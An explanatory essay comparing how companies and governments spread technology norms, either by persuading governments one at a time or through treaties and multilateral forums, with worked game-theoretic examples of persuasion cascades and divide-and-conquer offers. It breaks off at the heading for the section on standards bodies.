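# Setting technology norms: persuading governments one at a time or negotiating in multilateral forums

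## What technology norms are and the two ways of spreading them

A technology norm is a shared expectation about how the people and organisations that build, sell or use a technology should behave, whether or not it is law. Some are so settled that people hardly notice them, while others remain in dispute, such as those on police access to encrypted phones. Digital products cross borders easily, but most laws apply only within one country, so anyone who wants a rule to hold worldwide has to get many governments to accept it.

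A company or government can promote a technology norm in two ways. In capital-by-capital engagement, or sequential bilateral persuasion, it seeks agreement from one government at a time. In a multilateral forum, such as a treaty conference, an international organisation or a standards body, many parties agree on one text. Governments led many of the best-documented capital-by-capital campaigns, even when companies made the technology.

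### Norms, laws, standards and company policies

A dispute over one iPhone shows how these differ. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to bypass the security features of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple refused, arguing that it could not break the encryption of one phone without weakening encryption in general. The government dropped its suit after the FBI hired an outside party to open the phone (Finnemore and Hollis 2016, *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity*).

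The court's order was law, which a state could enforce only against companies within its reach. Apple's refusal was company policy, a decision about its own products that it could reverse without asking anyone. The phone also uses a technical standard, TCP/IP, the protocols by which devices on the internet address and exchange data. Nobody has to use TCP/IP, but a device without it cannot join the internet. The norm, which is harder to see, is the expectation among phone makers, security researchers and governments that someone who finds a flaw in the phone's software will disclose it responsibly, so that the maker can fix it. No company or government could cancel that expectation by announcement.

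Finnemore and Hollis break a norm into four ingredients, and the disclosure norm has them all. It applies to an identifiable group, the people who make, run or study software. It prescribes a particular behaviour. It carries a sense of propriety, so others disapprove of someone who ignores it. The expectation is also collective, though the reasons behind it can differ: companies want to protect their earnings, some researchers want a bounty, and states worry about national security. There was no such shared expectation on the question in the Apple case, where the culture of Silicon Valley conflicted with that of law enforcement.

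Law and norms overlap. A statute can create an expectation that outlasts the threat of punishment, and campaigners often want a treaty because it makes an expectation more credible. A law can also fail to produce a norm. Copyright law, for example, forbids much file sharing, but most users do not accept the expectation behind it.

Promoters put norms on paper in several forms:

- A treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, whatever title it carries. Blum (2008), in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, takes this definition from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.
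- Soft law consists of written commitments that are not legally binding, such as guidelines and declarations.
- A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a usually non-binding document in which two parties state what they intend to do together.
- A standard is a technical specification that makers adopt, mostly by choice, so that their products work together or reach the same quality.

A company cannot be party to a treaty in this sense, so when it persuades a government, the result is a memorandum, a contract or a change in that government's own law.

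### The life cycle of a norm

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes the spread of a norm between states as a life cycle with three stages. During emergence, "norm entrepreneurs", people or organisations with strong views about proper conduct, persuade a first group of states to adopt the norm. During the cascade, adoption speeds up as the early adopters and campaign groups press other governments, which go along because they want legitimacy, want to conform, or have leaders who care what others think of them. During internalisation, people come to take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as has largely happened with the immunity of medics in war.

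Many norms stall. The campaign against alcohol involved many of the same people as the campaign for women's suffrage, but it never won over enough states to reach a tipping point.

The tipping point is the threshold between emergence and cascade. Finnemore and Sikkink put it at roughly a third of all states, and say that norms rarely tip before then. Their main evidence is women's suffrage: it took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states, about a third of those then existing, to give women the vote, and some 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country had done so without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Afterwards countries did it with no such pressure. Land mines moved much faster. About sixty states supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 signed the treaty that December. (The 1998 article has them ratifying it, but ratification came later.)

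The one-third threshold is a pattern seen in a handful of cases, and the two scholars offer it as a tentative hypothesis, without a theory of why norms tip. They also think that which states adopt a norm matters as much as how many do. "Critical states" are those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose, or whose moral standing sways others. France and Britain both produced land mines, so their support in mid-1997 counted for more than that of a country that had never made one. South Africa under Nelson Mandela carried weight because of its moral standing. The norm spread even though the United States refused to sign the land mine treaty.

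The model fits companies only loosely. It explains the motives of norm entrepreneurs by empathy, altruism and belief in an idea, and its examples are people like Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped found the Red Cross. A company promoting a rule about its own products may believe in the rule, but it also has a financial interest in it, and the officials it negotiates with know that. Finnemore and Hollis do count firms among norm entrepreneurs, citing Microsoft's work on cybersecurity.

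### Who leads, and in what setting

Crossing the promoter (state or firm) with the setting (governments one at a time or together) gives four combinations.

| | Governments one at a time | Governments together |
|---|---|---|
| **State-led** | The American campaign for key recovery, 1996 to 2000 | The UN Group of Governmental Experts' norms for state conduct in cyberspace, 2015 |
| **Firm-led** | OpenAI's and Anthropic's memoranda with governments, since 2025 | Microsoft's proposals for global cybersecurity norms, from 2013 |

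Key recovery lets an authorised party obtain the keys to encrypted data so that police can read it. The AI companies' memoranda fit the table least well because they also cover matters such as investment and the use of AI in public services, and it is unclear how far they spread norms, if at all.

A promoter who persuades governments one at a time may hope for a persuasion cascade, in which the agreement of the first governments persuades later ones, which then examine the proposal less closely. A norm negotiated in a multilateral forum gains standing from the forum itself. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, points out that states that identify with the United Nations feel some pressure from its processes, and may feel less from those of a narrower club such as the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China and Russia.

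Campaigns to spread a norm rarely use only one approach. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to conduct cyberespionage for commercial advantage. Britain reached a similar agreement with China in October, and in November the G20, the group of large economies, endorsed the prohibition. States led throughout, and the sequence took about seven weeks. Approaches can also be combined permanently. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier argues that one-to-one diplomacy is an efficient part of that regime and not a rival to it, because the superpowers could threaten or bribe particular states alongside the treaty meant for everyone.

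Blum observes that a multilateral negotiation is often a series of bilateral ones that builds towards a coalition. Her example is the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which set up the postwar monetary system. John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British delegation, reported that the real negotiation was between Britain and the United States, and that the other delegations could take the result or leave it.

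### Measuring speed and durability

Speed is the time from the proposal of a norm to its adoption by a given number of governments. Measuring it requires choosing a start and an end point. Women's suffrage took 82 years to reach twenty states if we count from the first women's rights convention, at Seneca Falls in 1848, but 26 years if we count from 1904, when campaigners founded an international association. The end point could be adoption by a third of all states, which today means about 65. It could also be a treaty's entry into force, when it begins to bind the states that ratified it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest this as a rough proxy for critical mass, but negotiators choose how many ratifications a treaty needs to enter into force. The African Union's 2014 cybersecurity convention needed only fifteen.

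Which route looks faster can depend on how speed is measured. Separate talks can produce a first adopter within months, while a treaty conference may produce none for years and then a hundred signatures in a day. A fair comparison therefore has to report how long it took to reach the first few governments and then a large share of them, and when the critical states adopted the norm.

A norm is durable if it survives a change of government in the states that adopted it, the defection of a leading state, and a change in its promoter's interests. The third test matters most for firm-led norms, since a company can change its strategy, owners or main product in a few years. All three tests take time, so a norm from 2025 has barely been tested.

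A treaty's text may stay intact for decades while states stop caring about the norm it sets or the technology changes. Blum notes that multilateral treaties are stable partly because an amendment binds only the parties that consent to it, which makes renegotiation slow and difficult. Two governments can revise a bilateral deal far more easily, although the stronger one may use that to extract better terms.

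Adoption, which means accepting a norm in words or law, is also different from compliance, which means behaving as the norm requires. After the 2015 agreement with China, security experts disagreed over whether Chinese commercial espionage had fallen at all. Lupu, a political scientist, studied three human-rights treaties and found that ratifying the convention on discrimination against women appeared to improve women's political, economic and social rights. Ratifying the convention against torture or the covenant on civil and political rights had no significant effect on violent practices such as torture and extrajudicial killing.

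A norm can put pressure even on a state that adopts it insincerely. The Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Accords of 1975 without meaning to honour their human-rights clauses, and activists then used its signature to press for change. The excuses a state makes for breaking a norm may also show that the norm exists. The United States took care to explain why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, which it would hardly have done if nobody had objected to them.

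### Two obstacles to comparing the routes

#### Selection

Simple comparisons of the two routes are weak because promoters do not assign issues to them at random. If easy issues go to one route and hard ones to the other, the route with the easy issues will look faster and more durable whatever its merits. Some issues are easy to settle once everyone meets. Blum gives the allocation of radio frequencies as a case for multilateral agreement. States mostly need a common answer, and once they have one, nobody gains by departing from it. Commercial espionage is harder to settle because each state gains by cheating. Comparing a frequency plan with an espionage pact would therefore reveal little about the relative merits of forums and bilateral talks.

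Cost also affects the choice between one multilateral deal and separate bilateral ones. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* models a founder that must compensate other states for joining. A uniform deal has to be generous enough for the most reluctant member, so everyone else receives more than they needed, an excess called the "member surplus". Separate deals avoid this surplus but multiply the cost of negotiating. Suppose three governments would join for 1, 2 and 10 units of aid. One uniform offer costs 30 and three tailored offers cost 13. If each negotiation costs 2 units, the single deal costs 32 in total and the separate deals cost 19. If each negotiation costs 10, the totals are 40 and 43, and the single deal is cheaper. Separate deals are therefore more attractive on issues where governments' reluctance varies a great deal, which are often the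 difficult ones.

There is evidence that designers respond to such problems. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) reviewed eight case studies to test whether the design of international institutions follows from the problems they address. Nearly 70 per cent of the findings strongly supported its conjectures and about 11 per cent strongly contradicted them, but the conjecture that states restrict membership when enforcement is hard failed in all three studies that examined it. Business interests also play a part. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Institutional Choice* (De Bièvre and van Ommeren, 2021) traces the choice of negotiating route in trade to the firms and sectors that stand to gain. But the issue does not fully determine the route. *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism* notes that trade rests on a multilateral agreement while the avoidance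 of double taxation rests on about 2,000 bilateral treaties, even though the economic rationale is similar.

Selection also distorts compliance figures, because states choose treaties they can keep. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras with 75 per cent fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras have switched to easier pieces. The remedy is to ask about "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In the paper's example of two states cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37 per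 cent.

Researchers dispute how much of the good record is due to selection. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) challenged earlier work on a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's treaty, asking whether states complied because they had signed or because of the conditions that led them to sign. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them, so evidence of screening does not rule out a real effect. The best available protection against mistaking selection for an effect is to compare the two routes on the same issue and look at how much change each agreement called for from governments. Blum (2008) found little systematic work of this kind.

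#### Rules that spread without persuasion

A jurisdiction with a large market can spread its rules abroad without persuading other governments to adopt them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the seat of the European Union's main institutions. According to Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, it works where a jurisdiction has a big market, has the capacity and the will to set strict rules, and regulates targets that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. The product or practice must also be hard to divide, so that a company finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to keep a separate version for Europe. Companies that have already paid to comply then have a reason to ask their own governments for the same rule, so that local competitors bear the cost as well. Bradford (2015), in *Exporting standards*, argues that market forces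 alone are enough, without international institutions or the cooperation of other nations.

Bradford's claim concerned the European market of those years, in fields such as privacy, competition, health and the environment, and it may hold more or less strongly now. When comparing routes, it is hard to tell which one led a government to adopt a rule. Suppose a company tours ten capitals promoting a rule that Europe already enforces, and eight governments adopt it. The tour may have persuaded them, or their industries may already have been following the European rule. Dates can help: if exporters changed their products before the talks began, the market was probably the main cause. Europe's influence is also hard to assign to one route because the EU exports its norms through bilateral and multilateral channels as well as unilateral ones, as Patrin (2021) notes in a review of Bradford's book.

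## How persuading governments one at a time works

A promoter who tries to persuade governments one at a time to adopt a rule has to decide whom to see first, what to offer and how much evidence to show. The order matters because each agreement can change what the remaining governments believe about the rule, and sometimes what they lose by refusing it. Economists have modelled both effects, but mostly for committees, buyers and shareholders, so applying their results to governments is partly an analogy.

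### Choosing whom to approach first

James Sebenius, a Harvard Business School professor who studies negotiation, considers the usual advice to sign up allies first unreliable. His counterexample, in *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, is the coalition that the United States built after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Israel looked like the strongest American ally in the region, but its formal membership might have kept many Arab states away. The United States left Israel out, relied on its tacit support and began with other countries.

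Sebenius recommends "backward mapping" instead. The promoter lists the parties, their interests and what each would do without a deal, and estimates how hard each is to win and how much its agreement is worth. It then works out which parties influence, defer to or owe favours to which others. Next it picks the hardest party to persuade and asks which earlier agreements would make that party most likely to accept. It asks the same question about the hardest of those earlier parties, and so on back to the present.

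Suppose a promoter needs government D, which follows B on technical matters and resents pressure from A. Using backward mapping, the promoter would approach B before D and keep A out of the early talks, even if A were ready to sign immediately.

The US-led Gulf campaign also shows how differently two reluctant governments can respond. The United States wanted the UN Security Council to authorise force, and Secretary of State James Baker met other governments separately before the vote. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to test the case for himself. According to Military Times' *Master Negotiator* (2021), an excerpt from a book about Baker, he agreed to support the resolution only after talks in Moscow on 21 November produced no sign of Iraqi moderation. The Chinese foreign minister, Qian Qichen, told Baker at Cairo airport on 6 November that China would uphold every Security Council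 resolution, but he resisted one on the use of force because he believed that sanctions were starting to work. Baker replied that a united front was needed to convince Saddam Hussein. China abstained on 29 November, which was enough because an abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution.

Promoters also disagree about whether to begin with "harder" or "easier" parties. Muenster and Reisinger (2026) note that negotiators have faced this choice in settings from land purchases to political endorsements, and argue that it depends largely on differences in bargaining power. One of their examples is a landlocked country that negotiates over imports with each of its neighbours.

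### Tailoring the offer

Separate talks let a promoter offer each government different terms and arguments. One government may want investment and another a long transition period. Tailoring the terms also saves the promoter money, as in Thompson and Verdier's model.

The argument can also vary by audience. *Sequencing, Acoustic Separation, and 3-D Negotiation of Complex Barriers* (Green and Sebenius, 2003) studies how Charlene Barshefsky, an American trade negotiator, dealt with China over intellectual property, another state-led campaign. "Acoustic separation" means framing an issue differently for different audiences and keeping each from hearing the others' versions. A company might describe a product-testing rule to a finance ministry as a way to attract investors and to an interior ministry as protection against fraud. Both descriptions may be true, but the method becomes risky when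 they conflict.

### The first agreement as evidence

In *Consensus Building* (2007), Caillaud and Tirole formally model how one party's approval persuades another. A sponsor who wants a group to approve a project chooses whom to talk to and in what order. The working-paper version (2007) solves the problem for two members who must both agree, and then for larger groups.

The sponsor benefits if the project goes ahead, so it tries to make approval as likely as possible. A member gains G if the project suits it, loses L if it does not, and gets nothing if the group turns the project down. At the start nobody, including the sponsor, knows which members the project suits. Each member has only an estimate, p, of the chance that the project suits it. Everyone knows that the sponsor benefits, and could infer this from its making the proposal. The sponsor also controls the detailed evidence. A member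 who receives the evidence can study it, which takes time and effort worth c, and learn for certain whether the project suits it. Nobody else can check whether the member studied the evidence.

#### When a government examines a rule and when it just signs

Suppose a government gains 1 if a rule suits it and loses 1.5 if it does not. If p is the government's estimate of the probability that the rule suits it, its expected payoff from signing without examining the rule is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1.5. This is zero when p is 0.6, so the government signs unexamined only if p is at least 0.6. For a gain G and a loss L, the threshold is L / (G + L).

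Suppose that examining the rule reduces a government's payoff by 0.2, whether or not the rule fits. A government that examines it gains 1 if the rule fits, so examination is worthwhile only if the government estimates the probability of a fit to be at least 0.2. A very confident government does not examine the rule either, because examination protects it from a loss of 1.5 that it thinks unlikely. Above an estimate of about 0.87, that protection is worth less than 0.2. The two limits are c / G and 1 − c / L, where c is the 0.2 reduction, G is the gain and L is the loss.

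| Government's own estimate | Caillaud and Tirole's term | Signs without examining? | Examines, if it gets the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Hard-core opponent | No | No |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Mellow opponent | No | Yes |
| 0.6 to 0.87 | Moderate ally | Yes | Yes |
| Above 0.87 | Champion | Yes | No |

A sponsor facing one government therefore shows the evidence only to a mellow opponent, which then approves with probability p. A moderate ally would prefer to see the evidence before signing, but it will sign either way, so the sponsor has no reason to share it.

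#### A persuasion cascade between two governments

Now suppose A and B are like-minded governments, and each estimates a 0.5 chance that the rule suits it. Neither will sign without examining the rule. The sponsor takes A through the evidence, and half the time A finds that the rule suits it and approves. B knows that A saw the evidence and would not have approved a rule that harmed it. Because their interests are similar, A's approval raises B's estimate to 0.7. B now expects 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 from signing, so it signs without studying the evidence itself.

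The chance of winning both governments is 0.5, the same as the chance of winning A alone. If both had examined the evidence, the chance that the rule suited both would have been 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Each examination could lead a government to discover that it dislikes the rule, so the sponsor wants as few as possible.

If A and B are not similar at all, B learns nothing about its own position from A's approval. B's estimate stays at 0.5, so signing without examining the evidence has an expected value of −0.25, and B refuses. The sponsor can still present the evidence to B, but the chance of winning both governments falls to 0.25.

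Caillaud and Tirole measure similarity by ρ, a number between 0, where the members' interests are independent, and 1, where whatever suits one member also suits any other with an equal estimate. After A's approval, B's estimate is ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.5. This gives 0.7 when ρ is 0.4, and B would still sign if ρ were 0.2, so the cascade needs only a modest overlap between the two governments' interests.

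#### Why an eager ally may not help

If A is a champion, it will not study the evidence even if the sponsor provides it. B therefore learns nothing from A's signature, and B's estimate stays at 0.5.

A small increase in A's enthusiasm can make the project much less likely to succeed well before that point. Suppose every rule that suits B also suits A, but some rules suit only A. After A approves, B's estimate that the rule suits it is its initial estimate divided by A's. If A begins at 0.8, B rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and signs without examining the rule, so the sponsor's chance of winning both is 0.8. If A begins at 0.85, B rises only to about 0.59 and insists on examining the rule first. The sponsor then has to persuade B directly, and its chance of winning both drops to 0.5.

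Caillaud and Tirole call the best government to persuade the "informational pivot". This is the most favourable government that would still examine the proposal seriously and whose approval would sway the government with the deciding vote. It need not be the most sceptical government or the one with the deciding vote. Sebenius distrusts "allies first" because an ally can drive other states away, as Israel's membership would have done, whereas a champion's signature only fails to attract them.

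#### Larger groups

With more governments, one considered approval may not be enough. Suppose every government starts at 0.5, one approval lifts the others to 0.58, and two lift them to 0.65. The sponsor needs two governments to examine the project and approve it, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29, and then everyone else signs. The number of examinations a sponsor can ask for is limited, because the government that goes first always spends effort worth 0.2, and that effort may be wasted if the project needs the approval of every government that examines it. Once the chance that all of them approve falls below 0.2, no government will agree to go first.

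A sponsor can sometimes succeed more easily when it needs more signatures, because a government that would refuse to hear the case may still sign after a trusted neighbour has studied it. Suppose half of all governments put the chance that the norm suits them at 0.3, and half put it at 0.19, which is too low for them to look at the evidence. A sponsor that must win one government picked at random succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If it must win two, it has a 75 per cent chance of drawing at least one that will look. If that government's approval is enough to sway the other, the sponsor succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225.

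#### How well the model fits governments

In the model, the members decide together, and nobody gains or loses unless the group approves. When governments are persuaded one at a time, each can usually adopt a rule alone. B learns from A's approval in the same way in both settings, but the model's results for whole groups apply best to rules that are worth little until enough governments adopt them, such as a common technical format.

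Caillaud and Tirole also exclude payments to members. If A signed because the sponsor had offered it a factory, B learns less from A's signature, since A might have accepted a rule that did not suit it. They also consider only one sponsor, leaving open what happens when rivals or opponents run their own campaigns, as is normal in technology policy.

### When standing apart costs more than joining

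A government may also sign a rule it knows is bad for it, because refusing has become worse. Segal (1999) built a general model of this situation in *Contracting with Externalities*. One party, the principal, offers contracts to many others, the agents, and each signature affects the agents who have not signed.

One of his examples is exclusive dealing, in which a monopolist pays buyers to promise not to buy from a rival. The rival needs enough free customers to make entering the market worthwhile, so each buyer who signs makes entry less likely and harms the other buyers. A buyer loses little by signing once it expects the rival to stay away, so the monopolist can buy the later signatures cheaply. Economists call this strategy divide and conquer.

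In a version with three governments, A, B and C, each loses 2 by signing. A government that stays out loses nothing if no other government has signed, 1 if one has and 3 if two have.

| Government | Others already signed | Cost of staying out | Cost of signing | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The promoter pays 3 in total to get all three governments to sign, although signing costs them 6. A breaks even, B ends up 1 worse off, and C ends up 2 worse off. If all three had refused, none would have lost anything. C signs without payment because signing costs it 2 and staying out would cost it 3. The promoter saves money because each signature harms the governments that stay out. In Thompson and Verdier's model, the saving comes from differences in how reluctant governments are, but here the three governments are identical.

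How much the promoter must pay depends on what each government expects the others to do. If each were sure that the other two would sign, all three would sign without payment. If each feared signing alone, each would want 2, so the promoter would pay 6. Making the offers in order removes the uncertainty. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, describes offers that the top-ranked agent would accept regardless of what the others did, that the next would accept given that acceptance, and so on. He proves that such offers are best for the principal under a wide range of pessimistic assumptions about how agents coordinate.

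Chan also finds that, in a network whose members benefit from links with one another, the principal should rank agents by how much they value others' participation relative to how much others value theirs, lowest first. Applied to governments, this means the most generous offer goes to one that others want to join but that cares relatively little whether they do. The number of connections a government has does not affect its rank. Caillaud and Tirole's promoter instead looks for a government that resembles the others and will examine the rule with some care.

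Governments might try to hold out together. *Contracts and externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2006) rules out any coordination failure among the agents and assumes that an agent without a contract is better off when more of the others are also free, yet the principal still gets its way. The working paper, *Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray, 2003), describes two phases. The principal first makes good offers to several agents at once, then approaches the rest one by one with offers close to the worst outside option of all. If it can return to the same agent repeatedly, the agents may delay it, but they eventually give in and end up worse off than if all had stayed free.

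A government that rejects a technology rule others have adopted may lose access to a market or a data-sharing arrangement, be embarrassed at being the last to refuse, or find that its products no longer work with its neighbours'. In the three-government example, Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point falls between the second signature and the third.

From the outside, this can look just like a persuasion cascade, since signatures come faster and with less scrutiny in both. The difference shows when a government leaves. Suppose that signing imposes a continuing burden while the payments were one-off. If A withdraws, C loses only 1 by staying out but 2 by remaining, so C withdraws as well. B is then the only member left and has no reason to stay. If B and C had signed because they expected the rule to suit them, A's departure would matter only if it showed that the rule worked badly.

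### What a company can offer, and what it lacks

Companies have long needed governments' agreement for their own projects. For its A380 airliner, as Caillaud and Tirole mention, Airbus had to convince the relevant governments, and then had to persuade airlines to buy the aircraft and airports to rebuild for it. That was a campaign for a product and not for a norm, but it drew on assets that a company could also use for a norm. A company can offer several things that a diplomat usually cannot:

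- Expertise. Its engineers know how the product works, and can explain it to officials who would otherwise need months to learn. In Caillaud and Tirole's model, anything that makes the evidence cheaper to study raises the chance of approval.
- Investment, such as a factory, a laboratory or a data centre. A diplomat can promise aid, but can seldom tell a private company where to build.
- Access to the product, for instance at an early date or a lower price.
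- Testing. A company can open a product to a government's own specialists before release, as an AI developer does when it gives a public institute a model to examine. Then the government's approval rests on something it has seen.

Testing makes a government's approval more informative to the next government, but a large investment makes it less informative, because outsiders can't tell how much the money influenced the decision. A company that relies on like-minded governments following the first should probably get the approval before it announces the investment, or keep the two visibly separate.

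A company also has less to bargain with than a diplomat. It can bind only itself, so it cannot promise that its competitors will follow a rule or that its home country will legislate. David Aaron, the envoy who took the American key-recovery proposal from capital to capital, spoke for a government. A company has no vote in a treaty conference or the United Nations, so it cannot trade support on one issue for support on another. Nor can it offer military protection or a tariff cut, and anti-bribery laws limit what it may give to officials.

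*Coercion through IOs*, which examines the Gulf War of 1990–91, explains why a powerful state may want the Security Council's approval before it acts. The council's members have varied interests that represent those of other states, so its involvement gives foreign leaders and their publics credible information about the state's intentions and the likely consequences. A company cannot provide that kind of reassurance itself, because everyone knows what it stands to gain.

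In Caillaud and Tirole's model, a sponsor's interest in approval does not stop a cascade. The members know about that interest from the start, and B relies on A's examination rather than the sponsor's word. A carefully examined first approval is therefore more valuable to a company with an obvious interest than to a promoter whom governments already trust.

A company often knows more than the governments it is trying to persuade. Caillaud and Tirole consider a sponsor with private information about whether a project will suit the members of a group. The members may treat it as they would an uninformed sponsor, but if it does not let them look at the evidence, they may also become suspicious and insist on more examinations before they approve. A company that withholds its test results risks that response.

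### Where the method fails

#### A refusal by a respected government

Because the governments are similar, A's approval makes the others easier to persuade, but its refusal makes them harder to persuade. With the numbers used above, if A examines the rule and rejects it, B's estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3. B would still look at the evidence, since 0.3 is above 0.2, but it is now less likely to approve and will certainly not sign without looking. A further refusal could push the remaining governments' estimates below 0.2, and they would then not look at the evidence. The promoter can reduce this risk by sounding out A in private, because a refusal cannot influence other governments if they don't hear about it. That is harder for a well-known company whose visits to ministers make the news.

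A ministry's approval may not last, because its legislature may later object. Caillaud and Tirole note that lobbyists have to persuade both a committee and the people it answers to, but they leave this two-level problem for later work.

#### Governments that compare notes

A sponsor can improve on the simple cascade by never revealing which government, if any, examined the rule. If A and B are again both at 0.5, the sponsor can ask A to examine the rule with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.4 and neither with probability 0.2. A government asked to sign without examining the rule then thinks the other is twice as likely to have examined it as not, which is just enough to persuade it to sign. The chance that both sign rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

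The trick fails if the two governments talk before they sign, because they then discover the cases in which neither has studied the rule. The ordinary cascade holds up better because A did study the rule and wants it approved, so B has nothing to discover. Caillaud and Tirole warn that this result depends on their assumptions, including that studying a rule reveals the truth perfectly. If it did not, A might want B to study the rule as well.

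Communication also threatens divide and conquer by letting some governments induce another to refuse. In the three-government example, A only breaks even by signing, while B and C lose 3 between them. If A refused, B would refuse its payment of 1, C would refuse too, and nobody would lose anything. B and C could therefore stop the campaign by offering A a small inducement, if they learned of the campaign in time and trusted each other to pay. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) studies, in theory and in experiments, whether communication and repeated interaction help people resist a leader who takes from some of them and shares the proceeds with others to buy their support. It shows that, in theory, repeated interaction can have limited effect.

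#### Inconsistent promises

Divide and conquer is cheap because the terms are unequal, but unequal terms invite complaints. If B and C demand whatever A received, the promoter has to offer 2 to all three, pays 6 in total and loses its whole advantage. In *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, Segal (2003) studied rules that forbid a principal to offer different contracts to different agents. He found that their effect depends on whether agents become more or less eager to trade as others trade.

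A promoter that publishes its terms faces demands for equal treatment, but one that hides them may have to concede more to get the later signatures. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can succeed when everyone can see them, but not when each agent sees only its own. Their result assumes that an agent who receives a surprising offer does not change its view of what the others received. Hiding the terms weakens the confidence that later signatures depend on, since C signs without concessions only because it is confident that A and B have signed, and B only because it is confident about A.

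Contradictory promises about the rule itself are just as likely to be discovered. If a company tells one ministry that a rule will keep data inside the country and tells another that it will let data flow freely, the contradiction will come out once both start drafting laws. The same is true if it tells two governments that each will host the only regional testing centre.

#### Governments that do not affect one another

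Both mechanisms require governments to be interdependent. If what suits A is no guide to what suits B, B's estimate stays at 0.5 and the promoter has to make its whole case again. If staying out does a government no harm however many others sign, each of the three wants its full 2. The promoter then faces a series of unrelated negotiations. Their order makes no difference, and none makes the next easier or cheaper.

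Persuading governments one at a time is harder when they are rivals. If a rule that suits government A tends to harm government B, as a standard built around A's exporters might, A's approval lowers B's estimate of its own benefit. Caillaud and Tirole call this "internal dissonance". A's approval can't start a cascade, and the rule has a chance with B only if B examines it directly. A promoter who needs both governments may lose one by publicizing the other's signature.

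The strength of these links differs between technology rules. A government that rejects a common format for electronic payments shuts its businesses out of transactions abroad, so each new adopter adds to the pressure on governments that haven't adopted it. A limit on how a country's police may use face recognition puts little such pressure on neighbouring countries, which can learn from the experience or ignore it.

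## How treaties and standards bodies turn proposals into rules

A promoter who visits governments one at a time chooses the order of the visits and the terms of each offer, but controls neither in a multilateral forum, where participants follow a written procedure and any of them can propose changes. States negotiate treaties and decide whether to join them. Company engineers write much of the text of formal standards, and national organisations vote on the result.

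### From mandate to treaty in force

States lead at every stage of a treaty, though companies and campaign groups lobby them throughout. Work usually starts with a mandate, often a resolution in which the UN General Assembly sets up a negotiating committee or calls a conference. The mandate limits what delegates may discuss, so governments that dislike an idea often try to narrow it at this point. The delegates then go through a draft clause by clause and keep disputed words in square brackets until they agree on them, which can take years.

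Adoption settles the wording of a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences choose consensus, which lets a single participant block adoption. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty this way at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, partly because it objected to a clause that made its own ratification a condition of the treaty's entry into force. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, and the Assembly adopted it 158 to 3.

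Adoption of a treaty does not oblige any state to join it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, signing most multilateral treaties shows only that a state intends to join later. A signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it need not carry the treaty out until after it ratifies, which means depositing a formal document with the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. Many governments first need their legislature's approval or a change in domestic law. There is generally no deadline for ratifying, so a state can wait decades after signing. A state that missed the signing period can usually accede, which takes one step and has the same legal effect as ratifying.

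The treaty itself enters into force when it meets a threshold that the negotiators wrote into it. The United Nations handbook gives examples that differ enormously:

- The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six accessions.
- The 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications, which took until April 2002.
- The 2006 tropical timber agreement needed twelve producer governments holding 60 per cent of the producers' votes, and ten consumer governments accounting for 60 per cent of imports. That threshold writes the critical states into the rule.
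- The test-ban treaty needs every one of 44 named states to ratify. Several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years after its adoption.

If a treaty does not specify when or how it enters into force, the presumption is that all the negotiating states must first consent to it, according to ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*. Negotiators can shorten the wait by allowing provisional application, in which a state carries out the treaty before completing its domestic procedures. The state can normally stop provisional application at any time.

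A state joining a treaty may also enter a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a clause for that state. Some treaties forbid reservations. If a treaty does not mention them, other states have twelve months to object, and those that do not are treated as having accepted the reservation.

Many treaties provide for review conferences after they take effect, and these can reopen old quarrels. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers agreed to pursue disarmament talks. According to Verdier, their failure to deliver has been a sticking point at every review conference.

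### From proposal to published standard

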